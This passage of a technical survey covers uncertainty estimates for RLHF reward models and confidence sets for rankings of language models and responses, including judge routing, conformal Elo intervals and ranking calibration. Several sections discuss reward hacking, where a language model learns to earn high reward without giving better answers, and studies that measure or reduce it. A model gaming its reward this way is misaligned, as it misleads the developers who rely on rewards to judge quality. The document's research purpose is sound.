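Statisticians usually study the difference between two rewards directly. Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their 2026 survey that with a linear head, Bradley-Terry training is a logistic regression on differences between embeddings. Standard methods for logistic regression then give confidence intervals for reward differences. They warn that real preference data fit the assumptions poorly, because annotators differ and developers often choose new comparisons based on earlier results.

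Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, allow for differences among annotators. Their model multiplies the difference in reward between two responses by a reliability score that depends on annotator characteristics such as age, education and experience with language models. They prove that the estimated rewards follow a normal distribution in large samples, which gives a confidence interval for each reward and a test of whether two responses differ in reward. In simulations with 600 comparisons, the 95% intervals for rewards contained the true value about 95% of the time.

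They then trained a reward model on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with annotators from 75 countries, and used it to compare two language models on 805 prompts. For a film review, the two responses scored 0.494 and 0.472. The interval for the difference was −1.138 to 1.183, which includes zero, so the result was a tie. For a Bloody Mary recipe, the scores were 1.445 and −0.101, the interval was 0.384 to 2.708, and the first response won.

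These intervals are probably too wide. Liu and colleagues add the two variances and leave out the covariance, reasoning that the responses come from different language models and are independent. But both scores use the same estimated weights, so an error in those weights affects both, even if the responses are independent. For dependent responses, they suggest an upper limit on the variance that is equivalent to the overlap rule and so even more cautious. In both examples, a gap had to exceed about 1.16 to count as a difference. Over all 805 prompts, the first language model had only six more wins than losses, but a test that turns most gaps into ties would produce a close result even if one model were clearly better.

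*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proves that its intervals for individual rewards reach their stated coverage as the calibration data grow. The proof assumes that new responses resemble the calibration data, which can fail when a language model is trained against the rewards. It also assumes that the distribution of rewards for a response has a single peak, which could fail if the population is split into two groups with firmly opposed views.

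Four responses have six differences, so a confidence statement about a whole ranking also requires combining several intervals into a set of possible orders.

### Mistakes that every model shares

An error that shifts the scores of two responses equally doesn't change their order, but an error shared by all members of an ensemble can, and it doesn't increase u. Suppose every member scores long answers one point too high. The members agree, so u is small, and the ensemble can rank a long, poor answer above a shorter, better one with high confidence.

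*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that such an error can't be detected from the members' scores alone, because the scores would be the same if long answers really were one point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels or an automatic check of correctness.

Their formulas also show how far the spread of an ensemble can be from its actual error. Suppose ten members each make errors with a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of members has the same correlation ρ between its errors:

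| Correlation ρ | Typical spread among members | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

As the correlation between ensemble members rises, their scores spread less but their average becomes less accurate. At ρ = 0.5, averaging ten members reduces error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones, and an unlimited number would only match two.

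This may explain why, as Afrin and Shihab recount, Gleave and Irving found only a weak relation between an ensemble's estimated uncertainty and its error in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). Using that uncertainty to choose which new comparisons to label worked no better than choosing them at random.

Later studies looked at reward hacking, in which a language model learns to produce responses that get high rewards without being better. In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduce it. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same that year, but also that all members share some mistakes, which training can still exploit. According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues got more benefit from members that already differed before reward training than from members that differed only in that training. All members of a *RewardUQ* ensemble start from the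 same pretrained model, so they differ only in their reward training.

Searching harder for a high reward makes shared errors more harmful. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper bound on how much the selected response's reward overstates its quality, apart from any error common to all answers to the prompt. If the average reward has normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the bound for the best of N responses is s√(2 log N), which is 1.7s for four responses and 3.1s for 128.

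### Penalising uncertain rewards

The simplest way to act on uncertainty is to lower the reward of uncertain responses. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, analyse three rules from Coste and colleagues. One averages the members' rewards, another takes the lowest, and a third subtracts a multiple of their variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are special or limiting cases of one formula:

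cautious reward = −t × log(average of exp(−r_k / t))

A very large t gives the average reward, and a t close to zero gives the lowest reward. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula subtracts the variance divided by 2t from the average.

The rules can give very different results when members split into groups. Suppose eight of ten members give a response a reward of 2 and the other two give it −2. The average is 1.2 and the lowest reward is −2. With t = 0.25, the full formula gives −1.6, but the variance rule gives −4.5, far below any member's reward. The variance is also hard to estimate with a small ensemble. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

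Arbitrary score levels can also distort these rules. In the table of five members, taking the lowest reward means using member 5's score for both A and B. A rule meant to combine five scores cautiously therefore uses only the scores of the member with the lowest scale.

Liu and colleagues tested caution in best-of-N sampling by choosing the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest score. A separate, stronger reward model then rated the chosen responses:

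| Candidates per prompt | Highest score | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The cautious choice was better in every row, by 0.7% to 2.2%. Adding the same caution to three other selection rules helped in 12 of 15 comparisons. However, the ratings peaked at 40 candidates and then fell by about 50 points under both methods. This decline looks like reward hacking, because more candidates should help if the reward model is reliable. The lower bounds did almost nothing to prevent it.

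Banerjee and colleagues used uncertainty during training by increasing the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model on responses whose rewards had high variance. For each combination of language model and reward source, they trained 80 models with this penalty and 80 with the ordinary one. The models trained with the variance-based penalty gave more consistent results. They also proved that, under their assumptions, this method is less likely to leave a model worse than it was before training. But in that proof, the method lets the model move no further from its starting point than ordinary training does. Staying close to the starting point makes results more consistent even if the variance estimates are poor, so these findings are weak evidence that the estimates identify the responses with unreliable rewards.

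### Asking a stronger judge

Researchers can also use uncertainty estimates to choose which comparisons to send to a stronger judge. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. It is more accurate than their reward model but much slower.

Xu and colleagues point out that a large spread among the scores of ordinary reward models may mean only that the models have learned different but equivalent scales. Their reward model reads the prompt and both responses together and predicts the difference in reward. Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change this difference, so the arbitrary level of the scores doesn't matter.

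The uncertainty comes from a method called SNGP, short for spectral-normalized Gaussian process. The language model first turns the whole pair into an embedding. A fixed random layer converts this into a longer list of numbers, φ, and a trained linear head turns φ into a predicted difference g. Once training is over, one more pass through the training data builds a matrix Σ⁻¹, which plays the same role as H in the Bayesian head but keeps the weights for evenly matched pairs. Then

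u = √(1 + λ φᵀ Σ φ), and the final predicted difference is g / u

Here λ is a scaling constant. The uncertainty u is close to 1 for pairs like those in the training data and grows for unfamiliar ones. When g = 2, the first response has an 88% chance of winning if u = 1 and an 81% chance if u = 1.4. The spectral normalisation in the method's name restricts the network's weights so that unfamiliar pairs stay far from familiar ones in the embedding. The model processes each pair in both orders and averages the results, so that position does not affect the verdict.

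The routing rule uses the reward model's prediction when u is below a threshold and the judge's decision when u is above it. The rule ignores whether g is close to zero, because a stronger judge may make up for missing training data but cannot resolve differences in people's tastes.

Xu and colleagues trained the reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. They tested it on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, whose pairs are designed to mislead a model that relies on style. Average uncertainty was higher on both benchmarks than on the HelpSteer2 data. When they sorted the benchmark pairs into ten equal groups by uncertainty, accuracy tended to fall as uncertainty rose. Adding the uncertainty estimate lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

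They compared the rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Threshold on u | RewardBench: pairs sent | By uncertainty | At random | RM-Bench: pairs sent | By uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 1.45 | 1.9% | 88.0 | 87.2 | 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
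| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| Judge only | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Routing by uncertainty was better than random routing at every threshold. On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of pairs to the judge achieved most of the improvement the judge could offer. On the benchmark's ordinary chat questions, this combination scored 98.3%, higher than either the reward model (95.8%) or the judge (95.5%) alone. The exception was safety questions, where random routing did better at the two lowest thresholds.

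By a rough estimate from the RM-Bench results, the judge was about 32 percentage points more accurate than the reward model on pairs above the 1.30 uncertainty threshold, and about 11 points more accurate on the rest. Among the pairs above the threshold, however, its advantage was between 30 and 35 points at every level of uncertainty. The signal was good at separating easy pairs from hard ones but did little to identify the hard pairs where the judge would help most.

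The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, so routing by uncertainty takes more time than random routing for the same number of calls. On RewardBench, routing by uncertainty still reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%. On RM-Bench, its advantage at the 1.35 threshold shrank from 3.1 points at equal calls to about 2 points at equal time.

### Better comparisons and better language models

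Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train a language model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The model wrote four responses to each prompt. The training signal for each response was its average predicted reward difference from the other three, so the method needed no absolute scores. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and scores out of ten on MT-Bench, which also uses a judge model.

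| Training signal | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Reward model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Routed by uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Routed by uncertainty | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| Routed by uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Routed at random | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
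| Routed at random | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
| Routed at random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward model alone. Routing by uncertainty added up to 1.7 points on Arena-Hard and 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, and it beat random routing in eight of nine comparisons, but the individual differences are too small to rely on. Sending 6.4% of pairs to the judge at random lowered the Arena-Hard result from 28.1% to 26.5%, even though the judge is more accurate than the reward model, so noise may well account for a point or more.

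The way the system combines the two sources could also have hurt the results. The judge answers only that one response is better or that they are tied, and Xu and colleagues convert a win into a probability close to 1. A probability of 0.99, for example, corresponds to a reward difference of 4.6, even if the judge's preference was slight. The pairs that the reward model is least certain about can therefore have the largest influence on training. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's uncertainty in future work, so that its less certain verdicts could be given less weight.

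## Which orders the data cannot rule out

*Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) gives a general method for finding the orders that the data cannot rule out, starting from an interval for each item's score. The method fixes the order of two items only if their intervals do not overlap. The fixed pairs form a partial order, and the confidence set contains every complete order that agrees with it.

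### Counting the orders that remain

Suppose the four responses in the running example have these intervals:

| Response | Reward | Interval | Interval at double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 to 1.3 | −0.2 to 1.8 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 | −2.0 to 0.0 |

In the narrower set, only the intervals for B and C overlap, so two of the 24 orders remain. At double width, the intervals establish only that A and B both rank above D. A and B can come in either order, and C can take any of the four positions, so eight orders remain.

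Rising measures the uncertainty in a ranking as the share of all possible orders that remain. In the example, this share rises from 0.08 to 0.33 when the intervals double in width. It reaches 1 when every pair of intervals overlaps. In a simulation with five items, quadrupling the standard deviations raised the median number of remaining orders from 2 to 24 out of 120.

The share of orders left open is harder to interpret for long lists. Rising ranked the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. by average travel time to work. The intervals left about 10²⁷ orders, which is less than one in 10³⁹ of all possible orders. Yet most of the states were in one large group, and the order of many pairs within it remained unsettled, so a tiny share does not mean that the ranking is nearly certain. Exact counting is also impractical for long lists, although one can write out all 24 orders of four responses.

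Some statisticians report a range of possible positions for each item instead of a set of orders, but this loses information. Suppose every reward in the example has a margin of error of 1.25. This settles only that A ranks above D, which leaves 12 of the 24 orders. A can then be anywhere from first to third, D anywhere from second to fourth, and B and C anywhere. Fourteen orders fit these ranges, including B, D, A, C, which the data rule out because it puts D above A. It is therefore better to report the settled pairs as well.

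### Six pairs, six chances of error

Rising proves that if all the intervals contain their true scores at once with 95% probability, the set contains the true order with at least 95% probability. Ordinary 95% intervals do not guarantee this, because four independent ones all contain their true scores only 81% of the time.

The set can still contain the true order when some intervals miss their items' true scores, because a miss doesn't always put a pair in the wrong order. In another of Rising's simulations, 1,000 items had true scores nearly four standard errors apart. Ordinary 90% intervals must have missed many of those scores, yet the set contained the true order in practically every trial.

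The correction matters when scores are close. Suppose the four responses have almost the same true reward, and an analyst computes a separate 95% interval for each of the six pairwise differences. Each interval is a chance to declare an order that the data do not support. If the estimates are independent and equally precise, at least one such error occurs about 20% of the time. Widening the intervals from 1.96 to 2.57 standard errors on each side reduces this to 5%.

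The right correction depends on whether the question is about one item's rank or the whole ranking. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes marginal from simultaneous confidence sets. A marginal set contains the true rank of one chosen item with 95% probability. Only three of the six differences involve A, so a marginal set for A's rank needs intervals of 2.35 standard errors each way. Simultaneous sets contain the true ranks of all the items at once with 95% probability, which requires intervals of 2.57 standard errors each way.

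A marginal set is enough if item A was chosen in advance. Anyone who computes a marginal set for every item and then reports the most striking one needs simultaneous sets instead, because at least one of many marginal sets is likely to be wrong.

For best-of-N sampling, we only need to know which responses could be the best. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software that lists every item that could be among the top few. In the running example, only A could come first with the narrower intervals, but A, B and C all could when the intervals are twice as wide.

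### Intervals for differences

Mogstad and colleagues build intervals for the differences between items, because an item's rank depends only on the signs of its differences from the others. As with reward models, this settles the order of more pairs than checking whether the intervals for individual scores overlap. With four independent and equally precise scores, a pair's gap must exceed 4.98 standard errors of a score to be settled by jointly valid intervals for the scores, but only 3.63 with jointly valid intervals for the differences.

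Their worked example ranks five US commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work, by a measure of children's upward mobility:

| Zone | Estimate | Standard error | Possible ranks (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4 to 5 |

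Trenton is clearly below Linton and clearly above Albany, but the intervals for its differences from Gordon and Jordan include zero. Trenton could therefore rank second, third or fourth among the five zones. Jordan's estimate is so imprecise that Jordan could even rank below Albany. The pairs whose intervals exclude zero leave eight of the 120 possible orders.

The full data come from studies by the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues, who estimated upward mobility across the United States. They wanted to direct policymakers to places with low mobility and help low-income families move to places with high mobility. When Mogstad and colleagues ranked only the 50 most populous zones, the confidence sets were fairly narrow. When they ranked all zones, they often could not tell whether a place had high or low mobility compared with others. Even the ranking of the most populous zones became largely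 uninformative when they used estimates from families who had moved, a way to separate the effect of a place from the kind of people who live there.

This matters for a housing experiment in Seattle and the surrounding county, which helped families move to neighbourhoods whose estimated mobility was in the county's top third. Mogstad and colleagues found that a neighbourhood could get into that third through statistical error alone. But when they applied the same method to countries' scores in the PISA school tests, the conclusions about the best and worst countries held up fairly well.

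### When large-sample formulas fail

All of these intervals for differences rely on large samples. As data accumulate, the error in an estimated score usually approaches a normal distribution, but the error in a rank does not, because a rank changes by a whole place whenever two estimates switch order.

A common shortcut is to resample the data many times, rank the items each time, and report the range that contains 95% of an item's ranks. Mogstad and colleagues show that with more than two items, this range can contain the true rank less than 95% of the time. Suppose an item is truly the best by a tiny margin, but its estimate happens to fall well below the others. The resampled estimates centre on that low estimate, so the item rarely ranks first, and the range may exclude its true rank. Intervals for the differences between items avoid this because they usually leave the order of a nearly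 tied pair undecided, but they still need enough data for the normal approximation to work.

*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) proposes a method that works for samples of any size. It treats the data as generated from the true scores and random noise with a known distribution. Anyone who knew the noise could remove it and find the true order. Because the noise is unknown, the method finds a region that contains it 95% of the time, then keeps every order that the data and some noise value in that region would imply.

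Suppose ten people rate a response on a continuous scale. Whatever the distribution of ratings, the number below the true median behaves like the number of heads in ten coin tosses, so it is between two and eight 97.9% of the time. The true median therefore lies between the second-lowest and second-highest rating with at least that probability, and calculating this does not require a large-sample formula.

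Chandra and Xie also apply the method to Plackett-Luce data. People picked the funniest joke from every possible group of three out of ten jokes. The table gives the average number of positions in a joke's 95% confidence set, next to the result of a large-sample method that resamples score differences:

| People choosing | Choices in total | Finite-sample method | Large-sample method |
|---|---|---|---|
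| 10 | 1,200 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 80 | 9,600 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Narrower sets are better only if they contain the true ranking often enough, which can't be checked for the jokes because nobody knows their true order. In a simulation with 16 groups of 100 observations each, the sets contained the entire true ranking 97.6% of the time, but each group's set covered more than nine of the 16 positions on average.

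Some of Chandra and Xie's narrower results depend heavily on an optional filter, which discards orders that reverse too many pairs of the estimated order. In one example, they ranked five countries by the 75th percentile of their billionaires' wealth. Their method allowed only first place for Russia and only second for India, while a large-sample method allowed every country any rank from first to fifth. But the filter let at most one of the ten pairs of countries differ from the estimated order, so no country could have moved by more than one place, whatever the data. The filter can also discard the true order, which weakens the guarantee by the probability of that happening. The joke example did not use the filter.

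### A few human votes and many from a judge

Language models are convenient to rank because each can take part in thousands of comparisons. Judge models make these comparisons easy to collect, but an interval based only on a judge's votes describes the judge's preferences. More votes narrow the interval but don't bring the judge's preferences closer to people's.

*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this with a small number of human votes. It ranks each model by its win rate, the probability that people prefer its response to that of a randomly chosen competitor. Suppose a judge gives a model a win rate of 70% over a large set of comparisons. On a smaller set that people have also judged, the judge's figure is 68% and the human figure is 60%. The judge's figure is eight points too high on the smaller set, so the corrected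 estimate is 62%. The method can also give the judge's votes less weight if they predict human votes poorly.

The method then builds a joint confidence region for all the win rates. It treats the order of two models as settled if the same model has the higher win rate everywhere in the region. Counting the settled pairs gives each model a rank-set, the range of positions it could hold. As the number of human votes grows, the probability that every rank-set contains its model's true position reaches at least the chosen level.

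The joint region makes the test stricter than necessary because it also covers every weighted combination of win rates, which a ranking doesn't use. For 12 language models at the 95% level, two win rates must differ by about 4.6 standard errors, while a simple correction for the 66 pairs would require about 3.4.

Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on 12 language models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as judges. Each run used 6,336 comparisons, but in the main experiments the method had human votes for only 990 of them, 15 per pair of models. They could not measure coverage on these data because the true ranking is unknown, so they checked how often the rank-sets were compatible with sets built from human votes on all 6,336 comparisons.

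Rank-sets based only on judges' votes were compatible far less often than sets that used human votes. When GPT-4 cast all the votes, the sets were narrower than the corrected ones, but the most likely position differed from the human result for seven of the 12 models, including the top two. Adding the 990 human votes reduced that number to three. Combining human votes with those of GPT-4 or Claude 3 gave a better balance between small sets and compatibility than the 990 human votes alone, but adding GPT-3.5's votes did not.

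### An order for each kind of prompt

A single leaderboard averages over prompts, but a language model that is best at coding may be mediocre at creative writing. Avelar Menendez lets the scores in a Bradley-Terry model depend on the prompt. Each language model's score is a base score plus an adjustment for each tag that applies to the prompt, out of ten tags such as "code" and "creativity". Comparisons on one prompt therefore also help rank language models on other prompts with the same tags.

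The study fitted this model to votes on ten language models from an Arena dataset of about 140,000 comparisons. For each tag, it computed 95% marginal rank sets for prompts with only that tag. The sets are wide, covering 6.8 of the ten positions on average, and range from 5.3 positions for code to 7.6 for problem solving and technical accuracy.

A few results are much more precise. For prompts tagged only "specificity", Grok-4's confidence set contains only first place. Qwen-Max ranks fourth on untagged prompts, with a set from first to eighth, but tenth on specificity prompts, with a set from sixth to tenth.

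These findings need some caution. There are 100 marginal sets, one for each combination of model and tag, and about five would miss the true rank even if each had exactly 95% coverage. Grok-4's set is one of the most striking. Prompts with a single tag may also be unusual. One of the study's examples, a request for brand names that combine Lego with writing a CV, has three tags.

### Intervals on the leaderboard's scale

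*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) estimates how human voters would rate a new language model without collecting human votes on it. The paper uses Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on a scale borrowed from chess. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning.

The approach was tested on 55 language models from an Arena dataset, with about 25,000 comparisons from each of eight judge models. The judges mostly got the order about right, but they exaggerated the gaps between models' scores. For example, if people prefer one model's answers to another's 60% of the time, it leads by 70 points, but the lead grows to 241 points if a judge picks the same model 80% of the time.

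The solution of Kargi and Salinas uses the strength of the judge's preference. Each judge scores both responses on six criteria, and they convert the average difference s into a probability of winning, σ(βs), where σ is the logistic function. They choose β so that the probabilities match human votes on other models. With β = 0.5, a one-point lead counts as a 62% chance of winning and a four-point lead as 88%, while the usual method would record a full win in either case. Using these probabilities reduced the average rating error from 45.9 to 17.9 points.

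The intervals come from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set their width. For 27 language models with known human ratings, Kargi and Salinas divided the error of each judge-based rating by its estimated standard error. They sorted these ratios and used the 26th smallest, q, to set the interval for a new model, which extends q standard errors on each side of its judge-based rating. If the new model is like the others, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 28 places in the sorted list, so the interval contains the human rating at least 90% of the time.

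They tested this on the 28 remaining models and repeated the random split five times. The table compares the usual wins, losses and ties with the calibrated probabilities:

| Judge | Width in Elo points, wins and losses | Coverage | Width in Elo points, probabilities | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 212 | 90.0% | 74 | 95.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 244 | 97.9% | 75 | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 261 | 95.0% | 78 | 92.9% |
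| Qwen3-32B | 132 | 88.6% | 78 | 92.1% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 220 | 95.7% | 78 | 95.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 187 | 95.7% | 103 | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 249 | 94.3% | 133 | 94.3% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 235 | 90.0% | 143 | 96.4% |

The calibrated probabilities make the intervals much narrower while coverage stays above the 90% target, but the intervals still cannot separate closely matched models. Two intervals that are each 75 points wide overlap unless the stronger model would win at least 61% of the time. For intervals 143 points wide, it would have to win at least 69% of the time.

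The guarantee also covers only one new model at a time, so these intervals do not directly give a confidence set of rankings. Under the simplest correction, 90% joint coverage for four new models would require 97.5% coverage for each. But with 27 calibration models, the intervals become infinitely wide at any coverage level above 27/28, or 96.4%.

Coverage dropped when the new models and prompts differed from the calibration data. Reusing the old value of q gave 71.2% coverage on a newer Arena dataset and 82.4% on a French one. Recomputing q on the new data restored coverage to about 94%, but this required human ratings for some of the models in that data. In a separate test on models that appeared after a cutoff date, calibration on earlier models gave 93.0% coverage.

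### From language models to single responses

The items in these studies took part in many comparisons. In Chatzi and colleagues' experiments, each language model appeared in about 1,060 comparisons per run, 165 of them with human votes. In Kargi and Salinas's tests, each model appeared in about 900 per judge. Even in the smaller joke dataset, each joke was part of 360 choices. A single response, by contrast, usually appears in one annotator's ranking or gets a few votes.

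Chetverikov and colleagues describe an exact test based on the probability that fair coin flips would favor one response at least as strongly as the annotators did. If all four annotators of a MultiPref pair prefer A to B, that probability is 1/16, or 0.063, which is above the usual 5% threshold even if this is the only test. A simultaneous confidence set for four responses has to allow for twelve tests, since either response in each of the six pairs could be the better one. The threshold for the first pair is then 0.05/12, or 0.0042, which takes eight unanimous votes to meet. With only the votes on one prompt, the confidence set will therefore usually contain all 24 orders.

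The rest of the information has to come from other prompts, through a model that generalises from them, such as a reward model with error bars. The method then carries over easily. Given the estimated rewards of four responses and the covariance of their errors, one can simulate errors, find how wide the intervals must be to cover all six pairwise differences at once, and list the orders that the intervals do not rule out.

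The coverage then depends on the statistical model being right. In another of Avelar Menendez's examples, the scores of five language models change in a straight line with prompt length. For extremely long prompts, the confidence sets grow until every model could hold any rank. Wider sets are sensible for prompts so much longer than those in the data, but their width is right only if the relationship is a straight line. If it isn't, more votes can narrow the sets around the wrong order. A reward model that overrates long answers has the same problem.

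Conformal prediction works without a correct model but needs calibration examples with known answers. For whole rankings, these would be prompts where the true order of the responses is known. In the running example, where 55% of raters prefer B to C, establishing which ranks higher would take roughly 700 votes on that pair.

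## Whether predicted probabilities of rankings come true

A calibration test compares predicted probabilities with how often the predicted outcomes occur, so one observed ranking for each of many prompts is enough, even if the true order of the responses is unknown. *RewardUQ* and most other studies of reward models apply this test only to pairs of responses. Thies and colleagues define calibration for longer rankings too, and a model can pass one version of the test but fail another.

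### Full orders, partial orders and top places

The strictest version is full-rank calibration. Among all prompts for which a model predicts the same 24 probabilities for the 24 orders of four responses, each order should occur as often as the model predicts. With the running example's rewards, raters should rank the responses in the order A, B, C, D on 26% of these prompts, in the order A, C, B, D on 21%, and so on.

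Sub-k calibration tests the predicted probabilities for the order of k responses, regardless of where the others rank. For k = 2, this is the usual test on pairs. When the model predicts a 55% chance that B beats C, B should win 55% of the time. For k = 3, one could check the probabilities of the six possible orders of A, B and C.

Top-k calibration tests predictions about the first k places. For k = 1, A should come first on 58% of prompts like the running example, B on 21%, C on 18% and D on 3%. For k = 2, the predictions include "A first and B second", which has a probability of 0.30.

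Each version also has a weaker form, which Thies and colleagues call rankwise. It pools all prompts on which one particular order has the same predicted probability, whatever the model predicts for the other orders. Suppose a model gives the order A, B, C, D a probability of 26% on both coding and poetry prompts, and the order occurs on 16% of the coding prompts and 36% of the poetry prompts. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, the average is 26%, so this prediction passes the weak test, but it fails the strict test if the model's other 23 probabilities differ between coding and poetry. Practical measurements mostly use the weak form because two prompts rarely get exactly the same 24 probabilities.

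Full-rank calibration implies all the other versions. With four responses, the chance that B beats C is the sum of the probabilities of the 12 orders with B above C, so if the probabilities of all 24 orders are right, the sum is right too. Of the other versions, only calibration on every place but the last implies full-rank calibration. A model that is calibrated for the first three of four places is calibrated for the whole order, because only one response is left for last place. Calibration on pairs does not guarantee calibration on top places, nor does calibration on only the first one or two of four places guarantee calibration on pairs.

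The weak test on full orders guarantees even less. Thies and colleagues construct a model that passes it for all six orders of three items. The true chance that the first item comes first is 33% on both of two kinds of prompt, but the model gives 50% on one kind and 17% on the other.

### Every pair right, every order wrong

In another of their examples, a model predicts every pair perfectly and every full order badly. Raters put three responses in all six orders equally often, but the model expects two of the orders far too often:

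| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Order C, B, A | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Each of the other four orders | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| A beats B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B beats C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A beats C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B comes first | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The predicted probability of every order is off by a factor of two. The errors cancel in the pairwise probabilities because the two orders given too much probability are the reverse of each other, so they add the same excess to both directions of each pair.

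A reward model combined with Plackett-Luce could not make exactly this mistake, because three equal rewards always give six equal probabilities. But it could make the reverse mistake. If the two columns were swapped, the model would predict 0.17 for every order, while a third of raters would say A, B, C and another third would say C, B, A. This is a milder case of the population with two firm camps. The model's pairwise probabilities would still be exactly right, but it would give B twice its true chance of coming first.

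If developers have checked a reward model only on pairs, they therefore have evidence for statements such as "A has a 73% chance of beating B", but not for the probability that a response is the best of four or the probability of a whole ranking. Pairs would be enough if raters chose as Plackett-Luce assumes, because exact pairwise probabilities would then determine the gaps between rewards, which determine the probability of every ranking. But a pairwise test doesn't check that assumption, which is likely to be false when raters belong to opposing groups or when some responses are near-copies.

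Training on pairs can cause a similar problem. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studies language models that predict what will happen in a given situation. It reports that the distribution favoured by Bradley-Terry training puts an average of 37.9% of its probability on outcomes that never occur in that situation.

### Parties and films

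Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of several ranking models on ten datasets, two of which contain real preferences. In one, the models use survey answers from 170 people to predict how each person ranks six German political parties. The other has 602 rankings of 15 popular films, based on star ratings. The remaining eight started as classification tasks, and a simple classifier produced each ranking by sorting the possible classes from most to least probable.

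The study compared five models. A neural network predicted Plackett-Luce scores for each case. A Mallows model used one central order and one dispersion for the whole dataset. A pairwise method trained a separate decision tree for every pair of items. A classifier treated each order in the training data as a category and divided the leftover probability equally among all other orders. The fifth model converted the pairwise method's output into Plackett-Luce scores.

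The pairwise method was usually the best calibrated, although it can only predict pairs. The classifier did best on four datasets with only three or four items but was badly calibrated on pairs of parties and films. Mallows was consistently the worst, as expected of a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. Plackett-Luce did better than Mallows but was still poorly calibrated on several datasets. The comparison favours the pairwise method, because Thies and colleagues corrected its probabilities after training and don't mention doing this for the others.

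Converting the pairwise method to Plackett-Luce made its calibration much worse, even on pairs. The pairwise method makes a separate estimate for each of the 15 pairs that six parties form. Plackett-Luce has to fit all 15 estimates with six scores, and only the differences between the scores matter. Suppose the estimates are that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.73. Under Plackett-Luce, the score difference between A and C has to equal the other two differences combined, so if the first two estimates hold, A should beat C 88% of the time. The usual fitting procedure gives 0.66, 0.66 and 0.80, so all three probabilities are wrong even if the original estimates were right.

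Thies and colleagues split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, so each test on the political data has only 34 people. If 34 predictions fall evenly into five bins, even a perfectly calibrated model will show a calibration error of about 0.12 by chance. In the eight converted datasets, the input completely determines the order, so there is no disagreement among raters for a model to predict.

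### Reward models on RewardBench 2

The test on reward models used RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses and only one is correct. Thies and colleagues left out a category that allows several correct answers. They evaluated the leaderboard's Bradley-Terry reward models, except for two trained with a method whose outputs do not work as Plackett-Luce scores. The probability that response i is best is

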